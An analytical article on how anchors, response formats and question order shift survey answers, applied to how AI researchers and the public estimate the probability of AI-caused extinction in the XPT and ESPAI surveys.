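The social security figure brought the estimate for education much closer to the truth but made the estimate for defence nearly six times too high. Respondents seem to have learned that government spending runs to hundreds of billions and raised their other estimates to match. The defence figure had a smaller effect, probably because it was close to what people already believed.

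The anchors hardly changed how people ranked the areas by cost, even when people reported much larger amounts. Only 2.8% of those who saw no figure ranked all the areas correctly, and the anchors did not significantly increase that share.

Later in the survey, respondents also said whether the government should spend more or less on each area. Lergetporer and colleagues found that an anchor tended to lower the spending people wanted in the area it described, which suggests that they took in the information. Preferences in the other areas stayed much the same. People who had read the social security figure gave defence estimates almost four times as high as the control group's, but were no keener to cut defence spending. The anchor may have changed the figures people wrote down more than their sense of whether the country spent too much. It may also be that few people base their views on defence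 on the amount spent.

### Response scales

In 1985, Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack asked German adults how much television they watched per day. One group chose from six options that rose in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", and its highest was anything over four and a half.

Both sets have a boundary at two and a half hours. Among people who saw the low options, 16% reported watching more than that, compared with 38% of those who saw the high options. Few people keep count of their viewing, so respondents apparently took the middle of the scale as typical and placed themselves relative to it. Those who saw the low options also rated television as more important in their own lives, presumably because their answers were near the top of the scale.

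Klein and colleagues successfully replicated this experiment in Many Labs. It asked about something respondents did every day, yet changing the response options more than doubled the share in the upper category. People estimating something they have never experienced should have even more reason to rely on the options.

The way a form divides the possibilities can affect answers as much as the range does. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students for the probability that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to various causes. The average for "natural causes" was 58%. When other students considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their averages added up to 73%, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming a cause seems to remind people of it, so they assign it some probability. A form with a separate question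 for each of several routes to a catastrophe could therefore produce a higher total than one with a single question about the catastrophe as a whole.

### Question order

Some of the largest order effects come from questions that appeal to fairness. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send news back to their papers. About 37% agreed when this question came first, and 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters. People who have just demanded access for their own reporters find it harder to refuse the same to others. Schuman and Presser, whose *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) is a standard work on such effects, repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. Klein and colleagues found the effect again in Many Labs, with North Korea as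 the other country for American participants.

Schuman and Presser also found that asking a specific question first can lower agreement with a more general one. They asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes, compared with 48% when it followed a question about a case in which the baby was likely to have a serious defect. Answers about the defect case were about the same in either order. Some respondents may have taken the general question to exclude the case they had just judged, and to others, not wanting more children may have seemed a weaker reason by comparison.

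The order of two questions can also change how closely their answers are related. *Priming and Communication* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1988) asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The correlation, which is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 for a perfect match, was −0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first, as though students were then judging their lives largely by their dates. Later work suggests this effect was unusually strong. When Schimmack and Oishi (2005) combined studies of life satisfaction, the average effect of question order was small.

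In 2002, the pollster David Moore described four Gallup experiments on question order, each with about 1,000 respondents. Half of each sample received the questions in one order and half in the other. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) gives the results shown here for each question.

| Opinion | Share when asked first | Share when asked second |
|---|---|---|
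| Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| Al Gore is honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 60% | 64% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
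| Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 45% | 33% |

The figures for Clinton and Gore, who were president and vice-president together, were 18 points apart when each was asked about first and only 3 points apart when each was asked about second. This is called assimilation. Gingrich and Dole were both leading Republicans, but the gap between their figures grew from 19 points to 31. In each of the other two polls, both figures moved in the same direction, either up or down. The four pairs look similar, and it would have been hard to predict these directions from the wording alone.

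Researchers who study question order usually pick pairs of questions that they expect to interact, so we can learn little from their experiments about the typical effect in a long questionnaire. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, instead used a Facebook survey that put its 53 questions to 11,793 users in random order. They estimated how the answer to each question depended on the question immediately before it. Only about 10% of the possible pairs showed any effect in their model, and it was usually smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The particular effects also changed depending on whether they analyzed pairs starting at odd or even positions, so many of them may have been noise.

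A question's place in the survey mattered a little more. Answers differed by at most about 0.3 standard deviations between the start and the end. Zhang and colleagues based this estimate only on completed surveys, about 30% of the total. This kept dropouts from distorting the comparison but left a more patient group than usual. In a second survey of 33 questions, they randomly assigned more than 12,000 people to a random order or to one of two mostly fixed orders. The fixed orders again shifted average answers by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations.

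The Gallup results are closer to this than they look. When about half of the respondents agree with a statement, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so Moore's shifts of 4 to 12 points are roughly 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations. The 1948 shift on communist reporters was about 0.7 standard deviations. Anchors generally have larger effects. In the hotel experiment, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by about 1.05 standard deviations for single numbers and 0.75 for histograms.

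### How far the results apply to AI risk

The probability of AI catastrophe is like the quantities that anchors affect most, such as the number of babies born in a day, because few people have a figure in mind for it and nobody gets feedback on their estimates. AI researchers are therefore probably more like the valuers working in an unfamiliar area than those working in an area they knew.

If anchors in a risk survey act as they did in the German spending survey, they will move the probabilities of AI catastrophe, nuclear war and pandemics together and leave their order largely intact. A ranking of the three risks would then be more informative than any of the probabilities alone. This would not hold if the anchor clearly applied to only one of the risks.

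Some respondents, unlike the participants in these experiments, already have a settled estimate. An AI safety researcher who has argued for years that the chance of extinction is 20% can write 20% whatever example the form gives. Such people are probably a minority among AI researchers, so anchors should have less effect in a panel of specialists than in a broad survey of the field. But the experiments on estate agents and judges give no reason to think the effect would disappear.

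When most answers are low, an order effect that looks small in standard deviations can still be large compared with the typical answer. If the answers to an extinction question have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, because a few people answer 80% or 90%, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves the mean by 5 points, which is as large as the median answer in the 2023 survey. The comparison is only rough, because the Facebook questions had short scales and their answers had no such long tail.

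Very small probabilities fall outside the range of these experiments. The widest pair of anchors in Many Labs differed by a factor of 500, whereas plausible examples for a risk survey could differ by a factor of a million. If the logarithmic index stayed at about a third, the answers would differ by a factor of 100, as 5% and 0.05% do. But the index might change, because people have some feeling for what 1,000 feet or 1,000 dollars means, and much less for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They might therefore rely more on the example, or treat all such numbers as practically zero.

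## The experiment that gave people examples of rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute tried much smaller example numbers in a public survey that it ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. According to Williams, the public survey asked college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, some of the same questions.

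### The first survey and the follow-up

The 912 graduates first answered in percentages, giving medians of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had first thought the institute could have skipped the experts and asked random people on the internet.

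The institute then surveyed the same people again and gave them a list of ten reference events. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Group and method | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
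|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, rare examples and 1-in-X format | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimates of a lesser catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, also fell sharply.

### How far the answers moved

The median probability of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The first drop cuts expected deaths from 400 million to about 530. A government that weighed costs against benefits would respond very differently to those two figures.

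The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The AI median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. Respondents seem to have lowered both estimates together, much as people in the German spending survey raised their estimates for several areas at once.

This effect is far larger than ordinary anchoring would produce. The first survey supplied no anchor, but suppose that people answering in percentages start from 50%, and that the newborn example of 1 in 10 million was the anchor in the follow-up. The two differ by a factor of 5 million. In the Many Labs experiments, the logarithmic index was about a third for most quantities. An index of a third would have lowered the median for human extinction by a factor of about 170, to roughly 0.03%. The actual fall gives an index of 0.88. The 50% starting point is a guess, but no plausible alternative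 brings the index down to a third.

The medians do not measure how many people changed their answers this much. Nearly half of the graduates may have originally said less than 5%. If all of them, and a few who had said exactly 5%, dropped to one in many millions, the median would fall to that level even though almost half of the sample still answered 5% or more. The mean would still be around 2.5% or higher, so a policymaker who cared about the average estimate would see only a modest change despite the collapse in the median.

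The two surveys' results are also inconsistent. In the first, the public's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In the follow-up, the median for extinction by 2100 was 300 times lower, although it should be at least as high because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2030. At least one set of answers must misstate what the typical respondent believed, unless the examples changed that belief.

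They may have had a reasonable basis for doing so. A 5% chance of extinction is 15,000 times the lifetime chance of death by lightning on the list. Someone who had never compared the two might find that absurd and revise their answer. But lightning strikes and births happen repeatedly, so their probabilities are frequencies, while extinction can happen only once. People shown a list of past pandemics and wars might have made a different comparison and given higher answers.

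### Examples and format changed together

The follow-up differed from the first survey in at least three ways: it gave examples, used the 1-in-X format, and repeated questions people had already answered. Because the same people answered both times, a difference between populations is unlikely to explain the change, but respondents were not randomly assigned to a form. Respondents who see a question again below a list of rare events may infer that the researchers thought their first answer was too high. Repetition alone seems unlikely to lower a median by a factor of 750,000, though it could have strengthened the effect of the examples.

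Asking for percentages or odds could change people's answers even without any examples. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the online post that presented the tournament's results, one critic pointed out that people usually see percentages in settings such as elections, where the chances are substantial, and odds in settings such as lotteries, where they are tiny. To this critic, 0.1% feels low and "1 in 1,000" feels high, though they are the same number. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 0.1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

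The 1-in-X format also makes it easier than percentages do to give tiny probabilities, and harder to give high ones. A chance of 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067% as a percentage, so respondents have to count the zeros, while in 1-in-X format they type 15 million. But a chance of 70% becomes "1 in 1.43" in that format. Respondents who stick to whole numbers can't report anything between 0% and 1% in percentages, or between 50% and 100% in 1-in-X format.

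Another commenter expected the rare examples to matter more than the format and offered a small bet on it. They also proposed two lists for a new experiment, one with rare events in percentages and one with fairly common events in 1-in-X format. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the format would require both lists, the follow-up's own form with rare events in 1-in-X format, and a fourth version with the common events in percentages.

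| Examples | Answers in percentages | Answers in 1-in-X format |
|---|---|---|
| Common events only | Coin toss 50%, roll of a die 17%, death in a car accident 1% | Coin toss 1 in 2, roll of a die 1 in 6, death in a car accident 1 in 100 |
| Rare events included | Coin toss 50%, death by lightning 0.0003%, newborn becoming president 0.00001% | Coin toss 1 in 2, death by lightning 1 in 300,000, newborn becoming president 1 in 10 million |

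Researchers would randomly assign each respondent to one version and ask them only once. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the examples, and comparing the columns the effect of the format. Because the first survey had no examples, a fifth group should get a plain percentage question without examples, to show whether the common events themselves affect answers.

Suppose the version with common events and percentages gives a median of 5%. Switching only to rare events lowers it by a factor of 100, to 0.05%, and switching only to the 1-in-X format lowers it by a factor of 10, to 0.5%. If the effects multiplied, making both changes would give 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If the median in the group with both changes were 1 in 15 million, it would be another 750 times lower, and the researchers could attribute that further drop to the combination of the two changes. A large further drop would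 make sense if examples have the most effect when respondents can compare them directly with the answer they are about to type.

### Choosing the lowest number on the list

The institute surveyed the public again with a different list that left out the rarest examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents chose the lowest number they saw. These people seem to have used the list as a ranking and put AI extinction at the bottom, so the number they gave came from the researchers.

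Karger thought the respondents might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, adding an even rarer event to the list would lower their answers again without changing their beliefs, so "1 in 30 million" would not be a measurement of what they believe.

Without a count, it is hard to know how much of the original result this explains. Both medians were somewhat below the newborn example of 1 in 10 million, so the typical respondent didn't simply copy it. They may have thought extinction less likely than anything comparable on the list.

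The percentage answers may have a similar weakness. Karger cited an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, rejected zero and suggested "maybe like 15%". A person may choose 15 because it is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100. Khan may also have meant exactly 15%, which is above the experts' median but still leaves an 85% chance of survival.

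### Whether experts would also give lower answers

People often cite AI experts' median estimate of a few percent as a reason to take AI risk seriously. The critic asked whether these estimates resulted from the percentage format, and suggested that the same experts might have said 1 in 50,000 on a different form.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be more fluent in probabilities than the general public. The critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but argued that the estimates of risk would still be completely different even if the new form lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000.

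Those hypothetical reductions would also remove the tournament's best-known disagreement. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the experts would appear slightly less worried than the superforecasters. The format therefore also affects comparisons between groups if some groups are more sensitive to it than others.

The employee's point about considered views fits the evidence from other subjects, where already having a figure in mind seems to protect people from anchors. The point is more convincing for the tournament's experts than for AI researchers in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which people often discuss extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about one in ten researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey had thought a great deal about the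 impact of smarter-than-human machines.

The tournament also gave the experts numbers. Its background material quoted earlier estimates, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others had treated Ord's figure as the pessimistic extreme and hesitated to go above it. If so, some answers would have been higher without his figure.

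Months of argument did little to change the participants' estimates. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Their answers could still change on a differently designed questionnaire, because participants could change their minds about AI without changing how they used percentages.

There is better evidence in the medians for earlier dates, which came from percentage questions too.

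| Group | AI extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The typical superforecaster was evidently willing to write one in a million as a percentage. Among superforecasters' nonzero answers for 2100, the highest was 100 billion times the lowest. The percentage format therefore doesn't confine people to numbers between 1 and 99, which weakens the idea that experts said 3% because they couldn't give a lower figure. The format may still have influenced which figure came to mind.

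The public's median, by contrast, was a thousand times higher for 2050 than for 2030, but only twice as high for 2100 as for 2050. Many people in 2022 may have thought that AI couldn't possibly be dangerous by 2030 but might be later. Or they may have used two kinds of answer, one for "practically zero" and one for "a real possibility", which started at 1%. If so, the examples of rare events could have moved their answers for 2100 from the second kind to the first, and a small change of opinion would have produced an enormous drop.

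Superforecasters' fluency with probabilities also has limits. They built their records mostly on questions that researchers had chosen to have likelihoods between 10% and 90%. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, whom the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes on a study of forecasting precision, reported that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%, and forecasters who can tell those apart may still have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

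The institute could settle this by giving the follow-up form to superforecasters and experts, but it had not done so as of Karger's interview in September 2024.

### Katja Grace's replies

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that the result gives little reason to doubt the 5% median in the ESPAI surveys. Her first argument is the one about rounding, that someone who thinks the risk is minuscule would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

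The public survey tests this argument, because people gave both kinds of answer. If rounding explained the difference between the surveys, most of the graduates would have written 0% or 1% the first time, and the medians would have been no higher than 1%. They were 5% and 2%, so Grace is right that rounding can't be the whole explanation. But it may explain a good part of the fall for AI extinction. If 45% of the graduates had written 0% or 1% while thinking of a far smaller probability, only about another 5% would have had to change their answers substantially for the median to drop to one in many millions.

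The AI researchers' median would be harder to lower. Of those who got version 1 of the extinction question, 47% gave at least 10%, so their median could fall to one in millions only if nearly everyone who answered 5% or less gave a tiny number, or if many of the higher answers also fell that far. If everyone at 5% or below had switched to practically zero and nobody else had changed their answer, the mean would have dropped by less than three percentage points from 16.2%. Rounding therefore has little effect on the mean, which could fall to the level of the public's second set of answers only if people who answered 10%, 20% or 50% lowered theirs.

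Grace also argues that if examples of rare events reliably and permanently lowered people's estimates, those who think more about the risk should come across such examples and often cut their estimates drastically. But researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines reported probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Those who had thought about it little or very little also gave a median of 5%.

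This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose how much to think about the subject. People who find AI alarming are likely to read more about it, which could hide any tendency of reflection to lower their estimates. A researcher can also spend years reading arguments about AI without ever comparing the chance of extinction with that of a lightning strike, while hearing colleagues give their own estimates in percentages. Superforecasters, who have the most practice with probabilities, gave much lower estimates than the experts, which is consistent with the idea that familiarity with small numbers lowers estimates. But they also differ from the experts in their knowledge of AI and in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

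Grace also says that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. The institute's second list adds some support, because people who saw it again chose very low numbers. But those people came from the same public sample, and the test did not separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. The original result is too large to dismiss as noise in a survey of hundreds of people. The exact factor of 750,000 is much less certain, because it depends on the particular list.

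### Which answers are more accurate

Researchers can test which method makes people more accurate by trying both on questions with known answers. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably more common and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the correct figure at around 1 in 50,000.

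Here the example raised the estimate, and the new answer was well above the probability in the example. Rodriguez evidently compared the risk with lightning and used other knowledge to decide whether it was higher or lower. Insufficient adjustment would have left the answer much closer to 1 in 300,000. A single guess is weak evidence, but it shows that examples of rare events can make people think as well as pull their answers towards a number.

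Karger expected that examples from across the whole range of probabilities would help most people, who seldom deal with chances of one in a million. The evidence is mixed on whether percentages are too high or too low. Morris, who set out the institute's research plans in 2023, noted that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, asking about extinction could itself inflate people's estimates, and a list of rare events could push people back towards giving extinction too little weight.

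Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a larger experiment on such questions. By September 2024, a few hundred people had taken part, and some ways of asking for low probabilities had produced more accurate forecasts than others. Karger did not yet know whether that result would hold up or how far it would apply to AI. He suggested moving in stages from questions about lightning towards questions about extinction caused by AI. For example, forecasters could be asked for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, where past figures still help but changes in technology could make them misleading.

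## Randomly assigned question versions in surveys of AI researchers

Only members of the public saw the list of rare events. The best evidence on how changes in a questionnaire affect AI researchers' answers comes from the 2023 ESPAI, in which AI Impacts randomly gave its 2,778 respondents different versions of several questions.

### How AI Impacts assigned the versions

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited people who had published in six venues to take its survey. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people reached took part. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, almost two years after their preprint.

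To keep the survey short (the median time was about 16 minutes), AI Impacts showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. It reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. Some readers mistakenly took the small group sizes to mean that many people had skipped the questions. High response rates matter for comparing versions because the groups would no longer be alike if one wording had driven away the people who disliked it.

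The team also had AI researchers and students think aloud while they read draft questions. This should reveal confusing wording, but it is less likely to reveal the effect of an anchor. The estate agents in Tucson, for example, rarely mentioned the asking price as a main consideration, though it clearly affected their valuations.

### Three versions of the extinction question

The three versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives these results.

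| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2: inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 3: AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(The text of the paper describes the last column as people who gave more than 10%, but a chart in the appendix has "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51% had gone above 10%, the median for version 2 would be above 10% too.)

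Although version 2 covers only part of the risk in version 1, its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had the same pattern in much smaller groups. Version 1 had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7% among 149 people, and version 2 had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5% among 162.

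One likely reason is that version 2 suggests how extinction could happen. Someone who reads "future AI advances" may think of better medicines and has to work out how extinction could follow, whereas "human inability to control" AI describes a possible cause. Tversky and Koehler's students similarly gave natural deaths a higher total probability when they considered heart disease and cancer separately. The ESPAI result is stranger because a single part received a higher probability than the whole. Psychologists call it a conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific story more likely than the general outcome that includes it, although no individual contradicted themselves here, since each person saw only one version.

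The grammar of version 2 may also have led some people to take the loss of control for granted and estimate only whether extinction would follow. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 10%, but on this reading they would answer 50%. If 8% of the group made this mistake and it raised each of their answers by 40 points, that would account for the whole gap between the means. AI Impacts had no version that would distinguish the two explanations.

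Either way, the doubled median exaggerates the difference. Slightly under half of the people who got version 1 answered 10% or more, compared with slightly over half of those who got version 2. Few answers to version 1 were between 5% and 10%, so the median was likely to be 5% or 10%. About 340 of the 661 people who got version 2 answered at least 10%. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, and another twenty or so would have brought it down to 5%, assuming that answers in between were as rare as for version 1. The means, which differ by about a fifth, give a better idea of the size of the effect.

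The hundred-year limit in version 3 had a smaller effect and lowered the answers, as logic requires. The mean fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, and the share giving at least 10% fell by about six points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Taken literally, the means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. That is a reasonable view for someone who expects very capable AI within a few decades, but the means would also look like this if many people paid little attention to the time limit.

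Answers may have changed more among the least worried respondents than the medians suggest. According to the preprint, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for version 1, 29 for version 2 and 19.9 for version 3. Since people favour round numbers, the ranges were probably 1% to 20%, 1% to 30% and 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of the people who got version 3 wrote 0.1% or less, and the time limit lowered the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.1% without moving the median. It would also mean that many AI researchers are willing to enter a very small risk as a percentage.

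### An added example of safety research

AI Impacts also tested whether adding an example would change people's answers. It asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". The question defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI and gave four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. A randomly chosen half of respondents saw a fifth example, about methods to "identify, measure, and mitigate biases in AI models".

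The fifth example made almost no difference. Grace and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between the groups, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.564). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.08 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the biggest ones in the Facebook survey is unlikely.

However, this was a verbal example in a question about priorities, and people chose from labelled answers, so there was no number to copy or move towards. Both groups also saw the other four examples. Adding a fifth kind of safety research changes such a list only a little, while the odds of death by lightning may completely change a reader's idea of what a small probability is. AI Impacts would have learned more about the influence of examples by showing some people none. The mention of bias could also have made safety research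 more appealing to some respondents and less appealing to others, so that the effects cancelled out.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Supplied numbers had a much larger effect on the questions about when AI would reach milestones. Half of the respondents got three probabilities, a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%), and stated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got three dates and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each one. For high-level machine intelligence, the dates were 10, 20 and 40 years away. For most other milestones, the last date was 50 years away instead of 40, because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

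The 875 people given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the 837 given fixed years put it 34 years away. A similar gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap is larger than the shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Grace and colleagues calculated the figures 17 and 34 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The curves have only two adjustable parameters, so they often miss one of the three points, which could in principle have created the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the answers directly. The table shows the median answers, including those for the full automation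 of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Milestone | Numbers supplied | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| High-level machine intelligence | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 10%, 50%, 90% | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Full automation of labour | 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 2%, 10% |

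The gap remains without curve fitting. In one group's answers, high-level machine intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and an even chance within 20. In the other group's answers, it takes 10 and 40 years to reach the same chances. So the difference was caused by the form of the question, not the curve fitting.

Simple anchoring on the supplied dates doesn't explain this difference, because it would have shifted the answers in the opposite direction. If the dates had pulled people's expectations towards them, the people who saw them should have put an even chance near the middle date of 20 years. They put it at 40 years, while the group that saw no dates put it at about 20. For the full automation of labour, the dates were all earlier than the 70 years that the other group gave for an even chance, so seeing them should have made people expect it sooner. Instead, people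 who saw them gave it only a 10% chance within 50 years, while the other group put a 10% chance at 40 years. The supplied numbers were also in different units from the answers, and anchors usually don't carry over from one scale to another.

Insufficient adjustment fits better if people start from the present. People asked for a year may start from today and not move far enough into the future, so they give too early a date. People asked for a probability may start from 0%, because the machines don't exist yet, and not go high enough, which makes the milestone look further away. In both cases they would be anchoring on values they supplied themselves, but this is only a guess, since AI Impacts did not ask respondents where they started.

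Some explanations don't involve anchoring. Asking when the chance will reach 90% presupposes that it will. Respondents could write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but few seem to have done so. Adamczewski gives a mean of 457,000 years for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which about four such answers among 875 would produce. On the fixed-years form, someone with doubts can enter a low number. The labels may also matter, since "an even chance" could suggest a looser standard than "50%" and so an earlier date. People who have to date an event probably imagine it happening, while people asked whether it will happen by 2043 may think more about what could delay it.

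AI Impacts has not tested whether the supplied years affect the answers. It would have to give one group 10, 20 and 40 years and another group, say, 20, 50 and 100, then compare their answers for 20 years. The accidental switch between 40 and 50 years doesn't provide this comparison because it affected different milestones. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

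The survey contains an even larger gap between two questions about nearly the same thing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap can't be attributed to any one difference between the questions, because their definitions differ, only the first includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the second follows questions about particular occupations.

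A factor of two in dates can't be converted directly into a change in the probability of extinction. The closest comparison is at the 20-year mark, where one group gave high-level machine intelligence a 30% chance and the other gave it a 50% chance, a factor of about 2.3 in the odds. Applied to a 5% risk of extinction, that factor would give a range of about 2% to 11%. A factor of 2.3 matters when comparing 5% with 10%, but it is far smaller than the factor of 600,000 in the public survey. The extinction question also resembles the fixed-years form, since respondents supply the probability in both, and that form made respondents more cautious about what AI would do.

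The same data could show whether seeing large percentages in earlier questions affects later answers. Half of the respondents had repeatedly seen 10%, 50% and 90% before the extinction question, while the other half had entered their own probabilities, many of them close to zero. AI Impacts assigned the extinction versions independently of these forms, so the comparison would be fair. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they have made the anonymised answers public.

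### How robust the 5% median is

AI Impacts argues that the median is robust because respondents gave similar answers to four questions: the three versions of the extinction question and the long-run impact question, where the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. The median on the extinction question was 5% for people in industry, people in academia, and those who had studied in Europe and North America, but 10% for those who had studied in Asia.

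The paper also argues that versions 2 and 3 cover only part of the risk in version 1, so if their medians are at least 5%, researchers as a group must put the overall risk at 5% or more. But version 2's median was 10%, so by the same reasoning they must put the overall risk at 10% or more, and the median among people asked about the overall risk was 5%. The argument assumes that the groups answered consistently, and the survey shows that they didn't. The 5% figure doesn't depend on this argument, since it is the median for version 1.

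A more serious problem is that every version had people enter a percentage in an empty field. No group saw a list of rare events or an example probability, filled in "1 in X", or chose from a set of ranges. If the percentage format raises people's answers, it raises them in every version, and the medians will agree however large the effect is. The four medians show that modest changes of wording don't matter much, but they can't show what a different numerical format would do.

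Grace and colleagues partly concede this. They treat large differences between forms as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and they say AI researchers might react somewhat as the public did to the rare events, though expertise and quantitative training may reduce the effect. They also report that the median probability given for extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

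The paper's figures on this last point are inconsistent. In one appendix table, on the long-run impact question, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The next table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the medians of 9% and 5% are the safer evidence.

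### Criticism of the wording and the sample

Several AI researchers have objected to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and he objected that some questions tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist.

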